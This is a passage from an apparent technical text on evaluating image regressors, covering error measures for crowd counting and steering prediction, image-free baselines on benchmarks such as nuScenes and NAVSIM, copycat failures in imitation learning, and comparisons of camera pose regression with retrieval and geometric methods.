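Network A has the lower MAE, but its average error on bends is four times network B's. The tolerance derived earlier for a constant error at 72 km/h was 1.6 degrees at the steering wheel. Network A would exceed that tolerance whenever its average bend error persisted through a bend, while network B would stay within it.

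### What percentage error changes

Dividing each error by the true count gives a relative error, which crowd researchers call normalised absolute error. It stops the densest images from dominating, as counters A and B show. It can also reveal improvements that MAE barely registers. Ma, Sanchez and Guha (2025), in *ZIP*, compared their counter, ZIP-B, with their earlier CLIP-EBC on the NWPU-Crowd test images. The MAE fell by only 2%, from 61.3 to 60.1, and the RMSE rose from 278.4 to 299.0. The average relative error fell by 30%, from 14.8% to 10.4%, mostly because of the sparse images:

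| People in the image | Relative error, CLIP-EBC | Relative error, ZIP-B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 20.6% | 11.1% |
| 101 to 500 | 11.8% | 9.9% |
| 501 to 5,000 | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| Over 5,000 | 22.1% | 21.5% |

But relative error hides how large the miscounts are in dense crowds. With a relative error of 21.5%, ZIP-B is off by more than 1,000 people on average in images of over 5,000.

Relative error is also undefined for an image without people, so it excludes the scenes where it is easiest to notice that a network counts people who aren't there. In addition, the relative error of an undercount can't exceed 100%, while that of an overcount has no limit. If 100 people are present, predicting zero gives an error of 100% and predicting 400 gives 300%. Suppose a network can't tell whether an image contains 100 or 400 people, and both are equally likely. Predicting 100 gives an average relative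 error of 37.5%, and predicting 400 gives 150%, although the MAE is 150 either way. Selecting networks by relative error therefore favours those that undercount, which is usually the more dangerous error.

For steering, percentage error makes the imbalance worse. An error of half a degree is 500% on a nearly straight road where the driver's angle was 0.1 degrees, while an error of 4 degrees is only 9% on a bend that requires 46 degrees. Errors are more useful when reported in degrees, separately for straight road, gentle bends and sharp bends.

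### Reporting error by range

Shivapuja and colleagues propose doing this routinely for crowds. They use a statistical procedure to divide the range of counts into bins, then report the mean and standard deviation of the absolute error in each. They found that DM-Count had an MAE of 71.7 on the 500 validation images of NWPU-Crowd, but a standard deviation of 376.4, about five times as large. Their plot shows an error of about 150 on an image containing nobody.

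They also combine the bins into a pooled mean and standard deviation, which are less informative than the individual bins. The pooled mean weights each bin by its number of images, so it equals the ordinary MAE. The pooled standard deviation is lower than the ordinary one because it leaves out the differences between bins. For FIDTM, another counter, on the JHU-Crowd dataset, the mean was 89.3 both ways, but the standard deviation was 323.6 for all images together and 278.7 after pooling, even though the errors were the same.

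The team also changed the training by sampling images evenly from the bins and adding a penalty that grows slowly while the prediction stays in the correct bin and faster once it leaves. With one sampling method, FIDTM's MAE on UCF-QNRF fell from 215.2 to 109.7. GenLoss became slightly worse on JHU-Crowd. Some of the comparisons between networks are doubtful, because the team's copy of one counter, P2PNet, had an MAE of 366.0 on the NWPU-Crowd validation images, whereas Wang quotes a published figure of 77.4. The evidence that errors vary greatly with crowd size is stronger than the evidence for the ranking of the networks.

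Developers can also use the errors in each range to correct a counter. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026), which needed crowd densities from video to test a simulation, measured a counter's errors at known densities and interpolated between them to correct counts at any density. It uses a person detector below 0.15 people per square metre, DM-Count above 0.35, and a mixture of the two in between. On two sparse patches the detector found 18 of 18 people and 36 of 40, so the researchers divided its count by 0.95. The corrections rest on very few hand-labelled patches and would probably need rechecking for another camera.

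### Measuring the worst errors

Even within one range, an average can hide a rare and dangerous miss. A high quantile of the absolute error, such as the 95th percentile, which 95% of the errors do not exceed, shows more of the tail. A single quantile can still mislead. Exactly 95 of Counter A's 100 errors are no larger than 10 people, so its 95th percentile is 10, but its 96th is 1,000.

It is safer to plot the share of images whose error exceeds each possible limit. Shivapuja and colleagues set these limits as percentages of the true count. A venue could instead set them as numbers of people and read off how often the counter's error exceeds the venue's tolerance of 20.

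The maximum error is rarely published, but the two usual averages give a lower bound for it. No squared error can be larger than the maximum error multiplied by the absolute error of the same image. Averaging over all the images and rearranging gives

maximum error ≥ RMSE² / MAE

For DM-Count on NWPU-Crowd, the reported mean and standard deviation imply an RMSE of about 383. The largest error must then be at least 383² / 71.7, so at least one of the 500 images had an error of more than 2,000 people. For ZIP-B on the test images, the same calculation gives a minimum of almost 1,500. The actual largest errors may be much higher.

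Extreme errors are hard to measure reliably. ShanghaiTech A has 182 test images, so only nine lie above the 95th percentile, and the maximum depends on a single image. If that image was badly labelled, the maximum may reflect the annotator's mistake rather than the model's. Larger test sets also tend to produce larger maximum errors because each extra image is another chance for a large error. Developers should look at the worst images individually before drawing conclusions from their errors.

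### The case for keeping MAE

MAE is easy to understand because it is measured in people or degrees. It doesn't require choosing a grid, bins or head size, which a team could adjust to make its own network look better. It also allows comparisons between networks published years apart. On ShanghaiTech A, the 2016 network of Zhang and colleagues had an MAE of 110.2, and ZIP-B has an MAE of 47.8. According to Ma and colleagues, MAE and relative error are more stable than RMSE, which is highly sensitive to labelling errors. If each additional person miscounted causes the same harm, MAE is the right measure of the total harm.

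These are good reasons to report MAE, but not to report it alone. Most of the other measures need no new labels. GAME uses the dots annotators have already placed. Signed error, error by range and quantiles need only the true and predicted counts.

Crowd counters are usually evaluated by average error, but some recent papers report more detail. Khan and colleagues listed the measures used for 35 crowd counters up to 2022, and MAE appeared for 34 of them and GAME for three. More recently, Ma and colleagues report MAE, RMSE and relative error, and break the relative error down by crowd size and brightness. *Crowded Video Individual Counting Informed by Social Grouping and Spatial-Temporal Displacement Priors* (2026) reports MAE, RMSE and a relative error, along with results by density. *Counting Through Occlusion* (2025) uses MAE and RMSE for its test on crowded scenes. *Crowd Detection Using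 Very-Fine-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (2025) instead matches each predicted person to a real one within a set distance and counts the matches, misses and false detections, so a missed person and a false detection elsewhere can't cancel out.

Wang reports only MAE and RMSE, and some of the pairs combine the best values from different stages of training, so no single version of the network achieved both. One variant reached its lowest MAE, 36.0, about 100 passes through the training data before its lowest RMSE, 87.6. By the end of training, its MAE had risen 10% from its best value, to 39.7, while its RMSE had risen 40%, to 122.4. Choosing when to stop training can therefore change the large errors far more than the change in MAE indicates. Publishing the true and predicted count for every test image would let readers check this and calculate whichever measure suits their tolerance for error.

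## Baselines that ignore the image

An image regressor's average error means little until it is compared with the error of a predictor that doesn't receive the image, tested on the same data. In *End-to-End Deep Learning for Steering Autonomous Vehicles Considering Temporal Dependencies*, Eraqi, Moustafa and Honer (2017) trained several networks on a public set of driving videos. On an hour of test driving, their simplest network had an RMSE of 23.3 degrees at the steering wheel, and their best had an RMSE of 14.9 degrees.

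Eraqi and colleagues didn't report the RMSE of always predicting zero, which holds the wheel straight, so readers can't tell how much the simplest network learned from the images. If this baseline had an RMSE of 24 degrees on that hour, the network would have learned almost nothing from them, whereas a baseline of 60 degrees would mean it had removed more than half of the error. They argued that 20 degrees at the steering wheel is only about 1 degree at the road wheels, but that is still about nine times the tolerance derived earlier for a constant error at 72 km/h.

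### The skill score

The skill score compares a model's squared error with that of a baseline on the same test data:

skill = 1 − MSE_model / MSE_baseline = 1 − (RMSE_model / RMSE_baseline)²

A perfect model has a skill of 1, a model that matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. A model with half the baseline's RMSE has a skill of 0.75, because the errors are squared. The unit cancels, so skill is the same whether the Udacity labels are in radians or in units of 25 degrees.

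R², the usual measure of fit in statistics, is a special case:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the test labels, so R² is the skill score against a baseline that always predicts ȳ. Nobody knows ȳ before the test, so this baseline has a slight unfair advantage. A baseline that always predicts some other constant c has a mean squared error of

MSE(c) = s² + (ȳ − c)²

where s² is the variance of the test labels. No constant does better than ȳ, so a model's R² is never higher than its skill against zero or against the training mean.

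In the earlier example of five crowd images, the counter had an RMSE of 45. Always predicting the mean count of 300 gives an RMSE of 141, so the counter's R² is 1 − 2,020.4 / 20,000, or about 0.90.

Some researchers use "R²" for the squared correlation between predictions and labels, which ignores errors of scale. A network that always returned half the correct steering angle would have a squared correlation of 1, but its skill against always predicting zero would be 0.75, and the car would leave the road on sharp bends.

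### Holding the wheel straight

Chi and Mu scored two predictors that ignore the image on the Udacity test clip. One always predicted zero, and the other always predicted the average angle in the training data. The last two columns below follow from their RMSE figures:

| Predictor | RMSE | Reduction in RMSE against zero | Skill against zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.2077 | – | 0 |
| Training mean | 0.2098 | −1% | −0.02 |
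| PilotNet | 0.1604 | 23% | 0.40 |
| AlexNet | 0.1299 | 37% | 0.61 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0948 | 54% | 0.79 |
| Their recurrent network | 0.0637 | 69% | 0.91 |

AlexNet and VGG-16 are image classifiers that the team adapted to steering. The recurrent network also carries information forward from earlier frames.

PilotNet's RMSE was 0.16 on a scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1, while always predicting a steering angle of zero gives 0.21. PilotNet's squared error was therefore still about 60% of this baseline's. The baseline is hard to beat because most driving is nearly straight. Only 17% of the training frames had an angle of at least 12 degrees or were close to a frame that did.

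The PilotNet result comes from Chi and Mu's own version of the network, because NVIDIA had not published an RMSE. Their version had more than twice as many weights as NVIDIA's original, and they trained it on the centre camera, without the side views. The score is therefore weak evidence about the network that steered NVIDIA's cars.

Skill also depends on the road. An RMSE of 2 degrees gives a skill of 0.99 on a winding road where the standard deviation of the driver's angles is 20 degrees, but only 0.36 on a motorway where it is 2.5 degrees. If most of the variation on the motorway is the driver's random fluctuation, even a perfect network will score badly. Skill scores from different roads are therefore not comparable. A high score also doesn't show that the errors are within the tolerance.

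### The usual size of the crowd

For crowd counters, the simplest baseline is also a constant, and the best constant depends on the measure of error. The mean count gives the lowest RMSE and the median count gives the lowest MAE. The difference can be large. In the earlier example of 95 images with 100 people each and five with 10,000, the two constants score as follows:

| Constant prediction | MAE | RMSE |
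|---|---|---|
| Mean (595 people) | 941 | 2,158 |
| Median (100 people) | 495 | 2,214 |

Counter A's MAE of 59.5 is 94% lower than the MAE from always predicting the mean, but 88% lower than the MAE from always predicting the median. A team that reports MAE should use the median because it is the harder baseline to beat. As with steering, a fair baseline takes its constant from the training images.

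The usual descriptions of crowd datasets don't contain enough information to calculate these baselines. For ShanghaiTech A, the published mean and range are consistent with any standard deviation from about 122 to about 1,110. If the test images have the same spread as the whole set, CSRNet's RMSE of 115 could mean a skill anywhere from 0.11 to 0.99. The true skill is probably far from both extremes, and anyone with the labels could calculate it in minutes.

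A fixed camera allows a stronger baseline, the average count for that camera at that hour on earlier days. Suppose that a network and this baseline produce the following results on an ordinary day:

| Camera and hour | Average on earlier days | True count | Network's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station entrance, 08:00 | 200 | 210 | 240 |
| Station entrance, 14:00 | 60 | 50 | 80 |
| Square, 08:00 | 100 | 110 | 80 |
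| Square, 14:00 | 600 | 590 | 560 |

The network is wrong by 30 people every time. Always predicting the overall average of 240 gives an RMSE of 210, so the network's skill against that constant is 0.98. But predicting the average for each camera and hour is wrong by only 10 people every time, and the network's skill against this baseline is −8. On an ordinary day, the venue would get better counts from a table of these averages than from the network.

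On the day of an unannounced concert, the square might hold 900 people at 14:00. The timetable would still give 600, while a network with its usual error would predict 870 or 930. Because a safety system is meant for days like this, the venue should compare the two predictors separately on unusual days, even if there are few of them.

Photographs collected from the web usually have no fixed camera or known schedule, so this baseline doesn't apply to much of ShanghaiTech A or UCF-QNRF. It suits video collections such as HAJJv2-CrowdCount, where crowd size differs greatly between videos. If frames from the same video appear in both the training and test data, a predictor that only recognises the video can do well.

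### Repeating the last value

In a video, the last value is usually a good guess for the next one. Forecasters call this guess the persistence baseline. If the mean and standard deviation s of the labels stay constant over time, and ρ is the correlation between successive labels, persistence has a mean squared error of 2s²(1 − ρ). Its skill against the mean is therefore

skill = 1 − 2(1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1

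With a correlation of 0.70 between steering angles in consecutive frames, persistence matches the skill of 0.40 that Chi and Mu's PilotNet achieved against always predicting zero, and at 0.95 it roughly matches their recurrent network. The actual correlation at 20 frames a second is probably higher still, because a driver who turns the steering wheel at 40 degrees a second moves it by only 2 degrees between frames. Persistence gets worse quickly as the prediction reaches further ahead, and the same movement would make it wrong by 40 degrees after one second.

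Chi and Mu did not compare their networks with persistence, which would have had an advantage because it uses the driver's last recorded angle. Their recurrent network instead receives its own previous predictions of angle, speed and torque. Without this feedback, its RMSE rose from 0.0637 to 0.0729.

Persistence is a fair baseline whenever a network receives the driver's recent steering, or measurements that reveal it. In *Augmenting End-to-End Steering Angle Prediction with CAN Bus Data*, Singh (2023) gave several networks the camera image and five readings from a Tesla, including how fast the steering wheel was turning. With the readings, RMSE fell from 0.0249 to 0.0197 for NVIDIA's network and from 0.0204 to 0.0061 for a much larger one. Singh did not test the five readings without the image, so the improvement may have little to do with the image.

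When the car drives itself, persistence is useless. The last angle is then the one that the predictor chose, so the wheel never moves.

### How a network learns to copy

A network can learn persistence without being programmed to use it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with camera images that include a car's dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these images can predict braking accurately from the light. When it drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, and the network doesn't brake until the light comes on. This is causal confusion, in which a network relies on something that accompanies the driver's action instead of on its cause, such as a pedestrian.

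The team tested the idea on simple control problems, a simulated one-legged robot, and three Atari games. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same demonstrations and gave one of each pair the expert's previous action as an extra input, which in the Atari games was a small number on the screen. The networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong, the extra input reduced the error on held-out demonstrations but also lowered the score in play.

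de Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in another team's driving experiment, set in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Adding the car's past positions improved the predictions on recorded driving, with perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the data) falling from 0.989 to 0.834. In actual driving, the distance score fell from 269 to 145, and the average number of collisions rose from 3.4 to 6.5. The number of collisions varied widely, so the drop in distance is the stronger evidence.

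*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the most common form of the problem, in which a network works out the previous action from earlier observations and repeats it. The paper gives the example of a car waiting at a red light. A network that always copies the last action is wrong only once in the recording, when the driver pulls away, but in a real car it would never leave the light.

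A test for copying measured how well each action of six simulated robots could be predicted from the previous nine. For the one-legged robot, the mean squared error of the prediction was 0.0086 when the expert controlled the robot and 0.0011 when the imitating network did. The network's actions were more predictable than the expert's for all six robots.

Their remedy uses a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the first network's internal features. Training changes these features to make that harder. The second network also receives the current action, so the first can keep whatever the two actions have in common. The results for the one-legged robot were:

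| Training | Error on held-out demonstrations | Reward in use |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 0.00089 | 293 |
| With the second network | 0.00948 | 683 |

The error rose more than tenfold while the reward more than doubled. A team choosing between these networks by their error on recordings would pick the worse controller. A version that also limited how much information the features could carry reached a reward of 1,086, still well below the expert's 1,780.

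Removing the past observations is a poor solution because a single observation doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Wen and colleagues found that networks with two observations performed better than those with one in five of the six tasks. Their own remedy brought no significant improvement when the inputs were images. Researchers are still working on the problem, and *GABRIL* (2025), for example, describes a training method that uses records of where people look.

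Experiments with planners, which choose a car's path, suggest that training on recordings causes the trouble, rather than motion data itself. *DriveMLP* (2026) reports scores from nuPlan, a driving simulation benchmark. Adding data about the car's own motion lowered the score from 61.3 to 54.8 for one planner trained to imitate recordings, but raised it from 78.8 to 90.4 for a planner trained by trial and error in simulation.

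### Planning a path without cameras

The best-known example of a predictor that does well without using images comes from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes recorded mainly in Boston and Singapore. Networks predict the car's path over the next three seconds, and researchers measure the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the one the human driver took.

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received no images. Its 21 inputs described the car's last four positions and headings, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. With only the past positions and headings, the average error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35, and adding the command reduced it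 to 0.29. VAD, a leading camera-based planner, had a published error of 0.37.

Zhai and colleagues also list an error of 1.03 metres for UniAD, another camera-based planner. But *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) notes that the developers of VAD and UniAD calculated their errors differently, so the gap between 0.29 and 1.03 metres is unreliable. The command also reveals part of the answer, because Zhai's team followed common practice and set it to "left" if the human driver moved more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds.

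Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, made a fairer comparison by scoring every planner with the same code. They also removed the past positions from the blind network, since a human driver had produced them. Their version, Ego-MLP, used only the car's current motion and the command:

| Planner | Cameras | Own motion | Average error | Collision rate | Road-edge crossings |
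|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | No | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP | No | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | Yes | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD | Yes | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD | Yes | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| UniAD | Yes | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |

Without data on the car's own motion, both camera-based planners had larger average errors than a car that continued straight on. With these data, they did no better than Ego-MLP on average error. But Ego-MLP's planned path crossed the edge of the road almost twice as often as UniAD's (last column).

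### Whether the benchmark or the network is at fault

Two predictors can have the same average error while failing in different scenes, so equal scores don't prove that a camera-based network ignores its cameras. Removing the images tests this directly. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, and they concluded that its planning was largely unaffected. But its collision rate rose from 0.33% to 0.54%, and its road-edge crossings from 2.47% to 3.71%. VAD was therefore getting useful information from the images, although the average error barely showed it. The increase in collisions is less certain, because it would be only about ten cases in a test of the size Zhai and colleagues describe.

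Li and colleagues also gave VAD half the car's true speed, which increased the average error to 3.19 metres. This shows that VAD relies on the speed, but any sensible planner would predict a shorter path for a slower car, so the test with blank images is better evidence that VAD makes little use of the images.

Much of the problem is the benchmark. Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows straight driving, where continuing as before is usually right. A less safe planner can also score better on the distance measure. When the team also trained a simple camera-based planner to recognise the road layout, its average error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres, but its road-edge crossings fell from 4.26% to 2.60%.

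A driving network that ignores the image will still crash, however low its average error. For example, a car that holds its wheel straight on a bend with a 50-metre radius is 1.5 metres off course after about 12 metres, or 1.5 seconds at 30 km/h. Zhai and colleagues called their own image-free network an "impractical toy". Its success is a reason to distrust the nuScenes ranking and doesn't justify removing the cameras.

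Others have since tried to fix the networks or the benchmark. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, attribute the shortcut to designs that mix the car's motion into the image features early. Their planner makes one plan from the scene and another mainly from the car's motion, then combines them. This might make the planner rely less on the car's motion, but the benchmark remains as easy as before.

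A newer benchmark, NAVSIM, leaves out scenes in which continuing at the same velocity works well. It also replaces the distance measure with a short simulation that scores collisions, progress and other aspects of driving, with 100 as the best result. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, list these scores:

| Planner | NAVSIM score |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 20.7 |
| Small network with the car's own motion | 66.4 |
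| DrivoR without cameras | 72.9 |
| DrivoR with memories instead of cameras | 91.1 |
| DrivoR with cameras | 93.7 |
| Human driver | 94.8 |

The simplest predictors that ignore the image do poorly on the NAVSIM driving benchmark, but a planner can often do well with stored features from earlier drives. Löwens and colleagues tested this by replacing the current images with features from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres of the same spot. These features contain the road layout and some information about the usual traffic, but nothing about the vehicles there now. The method is similar to estimating a crowd's size from the average for that camera and hour. It works when the car's initial motion already shows what the driver is doing. If the car is braking and the stored features include a crosswalk ahead, continuing to brake is a good plan for the four seconds that NAVSIM scores. The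 stored features were a much poorer substitute for current images on Bench2Drive and RealEngine, two simulated tests in which the planner's choices affect what it encounters next.

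## Simpler models that use the image

A network can beat every predictor that ignores the image and still be a poor choice if a simpler method does as well with the same image. The clearest evidence comes from camera localisation, where researchers have tested regressors and two older kinds of method on the same photographs. The task is to work out the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation, from one image taken in a place the system already has photographs of. A robot or car can use the pose to find itself on a map.

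### Three ways to locate a camera

Image retrieval finds the stored photograph most like the new image and returns that photograph's pose. DenseVLAD, a retrieval method from 2015, describes small patches all over the image by the directions of their edges, then condenses these descriptions into 4,096 numbers. It selects the stored photograph whose numbers are closest to those of the new image. A variant combines the poses of several similar photographs, using weights that add up to one. Neither version needs training on the scene.

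Geometric methods first triangulate a cloud of 3D points from the stored photographs. Active Search, for example, matches distinctive patches in the new image to points in the cloud. Each match narrows down the pose, because the 3D point has to project onto the pixel where the patch appears. The program computes candidate poses from small random sets of matches, then keeps and refines the one that agrees with the most matches overall, so a minority of wrong matches does little harm.

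Absolute pose regression skips all of this and predicts the pose directly from the image. PoseNet, which introduced the approach in 2015, is fast and needs no point cloud, but it has to be retrained to incorporate new photographs, whereas a retrieval system only has to store them.

### The argument that regression interpolates

Sattler, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of CNN-based Absolute Camera Pose Regression*, argued that networks like PoseNet have more in common with retrieval than with geometry. Their argument starts from the last layer of the network, which is linear. For an image I, the estimated position is

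ĉ(I) = c₀ + Σⱼ αⱼ(I) · cⱼ

where c₀ and the displacements cⱼ are fixed after training, and the rest of the network computes the weights αⱼ(I) from the image. Orientation works the same way.

Suppose every training photograph comes from a camera moving along a straight line. The network can fit them with displacements that point along the line. But every weighted sum of those displacements also lies on the line, so the network can't place a camera anywhere else, whatever the image shows. If the test photographs come from a parallel path 2 metres away, the error is at least 2 metres. Longer training on the same photographs won't help, because the network already fits them.

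Networks don't have to learn this solution, so the team checked what two of them had learned. They trained PoseNet and a later network, MapNet, on photographs from a ride up an escalator, and tested them on a ride down in another lane, with the camera still facing upwards. Most of MapNet's displacements lay along a line. PoseNet's were more scattered, but both networks placed every test photograph on the training line. Active Search handled the test well.

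Training paths that cover a whole plane remove this obstacle. The networks then generalised in some places, such as where the test path crossed the training path. Elsewhere, they tended to place the camera near where similar-looking training photographs were taken. When the training photographs were taken along several parallel lines, the networks could not interpolate properly even between those lines.

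The connection with retrieval follows from the same equation. For any training photograph J,

ĉ(I) = ĉ(J) + Σⱼ [αⱼ(I) − αⱼ(J)] · cⱼ

so the prediction equals the network's position for J plus a correction. This is true of any network with a linear last layer, including a perfect one, so the algebra alone doesn't show that regression is inaccurate. Sattler and colleagues accept that a network could learn accurate corrections from enough data. The case against the networks of 2019 rests on how they performed.

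### Scores against retrieval and geometry

These are some of the median position errors, in metres, that Sattler and colleagues compiled. The first five scenes are outdoors in Cambridge, and the last is a small indoor scene from 7-Scenes, another public dataset.

| Scene | PoseNet (2017 version) | MapNet | Retrieval | Blended retrieval | Active Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's College | 0.99 | 1.07 | 2.80 | 1.48 | 0.42 |
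| Old Hospital | 2.17 | 1.94 | 4.01 | 2.68 | 0.44 |
| Shop Façade | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.11 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| St Mary's Church | 1.49 | 2.00 | 2.31 | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Street | 20.7 | – | 5.16 | 15.4 | 0.85 |
| Stairs | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.03 |

PoseNet beat both forms of retrieval in three of the six scenes, and the paper claims only that no regression method beat retrieval consistently. PoseNet fell much more clearly behind Active Search, a geometric method, with an error 2 to 24 times as large. On the Street scene, blending 20 retrieved photographs tripled retrieval's error, probably because some of them showed other parts of the scene.

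On an indoor dataset with bare walls and repeating structures, DenseVLAD had a median error of 1.08 metres, or 0.49 with blending, compared with 1.31 for the best network. The dataset should have favoured the networks, since DenseVLAD relies on local texture.

The driving results are more worrying for a carmaker. Improved versions of MapNet located the car more accurately than retrieval did on a 1.1-kilometre route, but significantly less accurately on a 9.6-kilometre route, even though they had extra training recordings or combined several images.

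Adding views rendered from a computer model of Shop Façade increased the training set from 203 images to 9,412. MapNet's error fell from 1.07 metres to 0.33, and that of blended retrieval fell from 0.89 to 0.38. Both remained much less accurate than Active Search, which had an error of 0.01 metres with the original 203 images.

### Whether later networks changed the verdict

*Reassessing the Limitations of CNN Methods for Camera Pose Regression* (Ng, Lopez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2021) attributes the failure on Street to the training photographs. Nearly all of them face one of four directions, 90 degrees apart, so a network never learns the directions in between. To show that the scene was learnable, the team trained a network on the test photographs and got a median error of 0.89 metres, but this proves only that the network can memorise the scene. In a fairer test, they trained with synthetic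 views made from the training photographs but rendered at the test positions. The error was 3.54 metres, compared with 6.42 for the team's retrieval method, though this test still relied on positions that nobody would know in advance.

Their final method generates synthetic views without that knowledge, and the team describes it as the first regression method to outperform retrieval on Street. However, it still depends on retrieval, because it retrieves a similar photograph and estimates the offset from it.

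Synthetic views have since become much better. *Gaussian splatting*, a technique that represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs, lets developers render realistic images from new positions. *Adversarial Exploitation of Data Diversity Improves Visual Localization* (2024) used it to train a network called RAP and concluded that regression can generalise if the training data are diverse enough. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GRLoc*, compared RAP and their own network with older ones. The figures are median position errors in centimetres, averaged over four of the Cambridge scenes and all of 7-Scenes:

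| Method | Cambridge | 7-Scenes |
|---|---|---|
| PoseNet | 204 | 21 |
| MapNet | 163 | 28 |
| RAP | 56 | 5 |
| GRLoc | 37 | 2.75 |
| GLACE | 12 | 1.2 |
| RAP with refinement | 12 | 0.60 |
| GRLoc with refinement | 11 | 0.45 |

GLACE is a hybrid in which a network estimates the 3D position of each pixel and a geometric solver then finds the pose. Refinement also uses geometry, rendering the scene from the estimated pose, matching the result to the real image, and correcting the pose.

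Regression now has a lower error than the retrieval methods of 2019, which average 256 centimetres over the same four Cambridge scenes, or 167 with blending. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a retrieval system could store the synthetic views too, and extra views more than halved the error of blended retrieval in the Shop Façade experiment. Geometric methods are still more accurate. Without refinement, GRLoc's error in Cambridge is about three times that of GLACE. With refinement, RAP and GRLoc are almost equally accurate, so most of the remaining accuracy comes from the geometric step.

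Much of GRLoc's improvement also comes from geometry. It divides the image into a 16-by-16 grid and estimates a viewing direction and a 3D point for each patch. It then uses a fixed formula to calculate the camera's rotation from the directions and its position from the points. When Li and colleagues made the same architecture output the pose directly, the error on Shop Façade rose from 15 to 39 centimetres.

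The indoor differences are weaker evidence than the outdoor ones. They are only a centimetre or two, and the reference poses for 7-Scenes come from a geometric reconstruction, which may favour methods that work in a similar way.

The older description of regression is therefore still in use, with conditions. According to the survey *Video Understanding* (2026), absolute pose regression often trails matching-based methods and may behave like retrieval unless it has dense viewpoints or strong prior knowledge of the scene. *MERLoc* (2026) still compares it to interpolation and adds that it gets worse when the structure of the scene changes. Speed remains a good reason to use regression. GRLoc needs about 37 milliseconds per image on a powerful processor, and RAP about 13.

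### Tuning can outweigh architecture

A simple method can also lose because nobody tuned it properly. Lathuilière, Mesejo and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Deep Regression*, took two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and replaced the last layer of each with a linear one that outputs numbers. They trained these plain regressors more than 1,000 times on four datasets, repeating each configuration five times because chance alone makes the results vary. The table shows the better network's typical (median) run with its best preparation of the images, next to the best specialised method that the team listed:

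| Task | Measure | Plain regressor | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the head | Average error | 4.10° | 3.62° |
| Points on the face | Failures | 0.80% | 0.57% |
| Body joints, small dataset | Limbs located | 64.4% | 73.2% |
| Body joints, large dataset | Joints located | 61.6% | 92.4% |

The paper concludes that plain regression competes with specialised designs on three of the four datasets. That is fair for heads and faces but generous for the small body dataset, where the plain regressor beat only two of six published methods. Those six methods also date from 2018 or earlier.

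The results on tuning have held up better. Cropping, resizing and padding the images differently generally mattered more than changing the network. With one crop of the head images, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 both had a median error of about 3.7 degrees. With a tighter crop enlarged to the same size, ResNet-50 improved to about 3.0 degrees and VGG-16 worsened to about 4.1. A researcher who tried only one crop could therefore report either a tie or a clear win for ResNet-50, depending on the crop. For facial points, leaving a wide margin around the face raised VGG-16's typical failure rate from 2.4% to 12%.

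Architecture made the biggest difference on the large body dataset. The specialised methods use knowledge of the human body, for example by estimating limbs and joints together to keep the pose plausible. GRLoc similarly benefits from using camera geometry. Both results suggest that developers should be sceptical of a complicated network unless it adds this kind of knowledge or has beaten a simple network developed with equal care.

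### Counting people with simpler methods

Before deep networks, crowd counters usually measured a few properties of the image and fitted a formula to them. A program would subtract the empty background to find the foreground, then measure its area, the number of edge pixels and the texture. In the simplest version the count is a weighted sum:

count = w₀ + w₁ · area + w₂ · edges + w₃ · texture

This works when people are spread out, because each extra person adds a similar amount of foreground. Once people overlap, an extra person may add almost none. Overlap also causes problems for head detectors.

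Zhang and colleagues compared their 2016 density network with methods based on hand-made features. The UCSD dataset shows a single walkway from a fixed camera:

| Test set | Average number of people | MAE, hand-made features | MAE, density network |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD | 25 | 2.24 | 1.07 |
| ShanghaiTech B | 124 | 59.1 | 26.4 |
| ShanghaiTech A | 501 | 303.2 | 110.2 |

The network cut the error by at least half on every dataset, but the practical value of the reduction varies widely. On the UCSD walkway the reduction is about one person, which makes no difference to stewards who can tolerate an error of 20. On ShanghaiTech A it is almost 200 people. The rows also differ in more than crowd density. The UCSD method learned from the same camera that supplied its test images, whereas ShanghaiTech A contains unrelated photographs from the internet. The feature-based method for ShanghaiTech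 also used only texture, so a better-tuned version might have come closer to the network.

Detectors follow a similar pattern. On 50 photographs averaging about 1,280 people each, Zhang and colleagues listed an MAE of 656 for a method built around a head detector and 378 for their network. But detectors can be the better choice in sparse scenes, as in the mixed counter of *Model Capacity Frontier*.

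### Finding the lane, then steering

The simpler rival to a steering regressor first finds the lane and then calculates how to follow it. An older lane detector looks for bright, narrow stripes, converts them to positions on the road and fits a smooth curve to each side. A controller then steers towards a point on the centre line. If that point is d metres away and lies x metres to one side of the direction in which the car is heading, the arc that reaches it has

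1/r = 2x / d²

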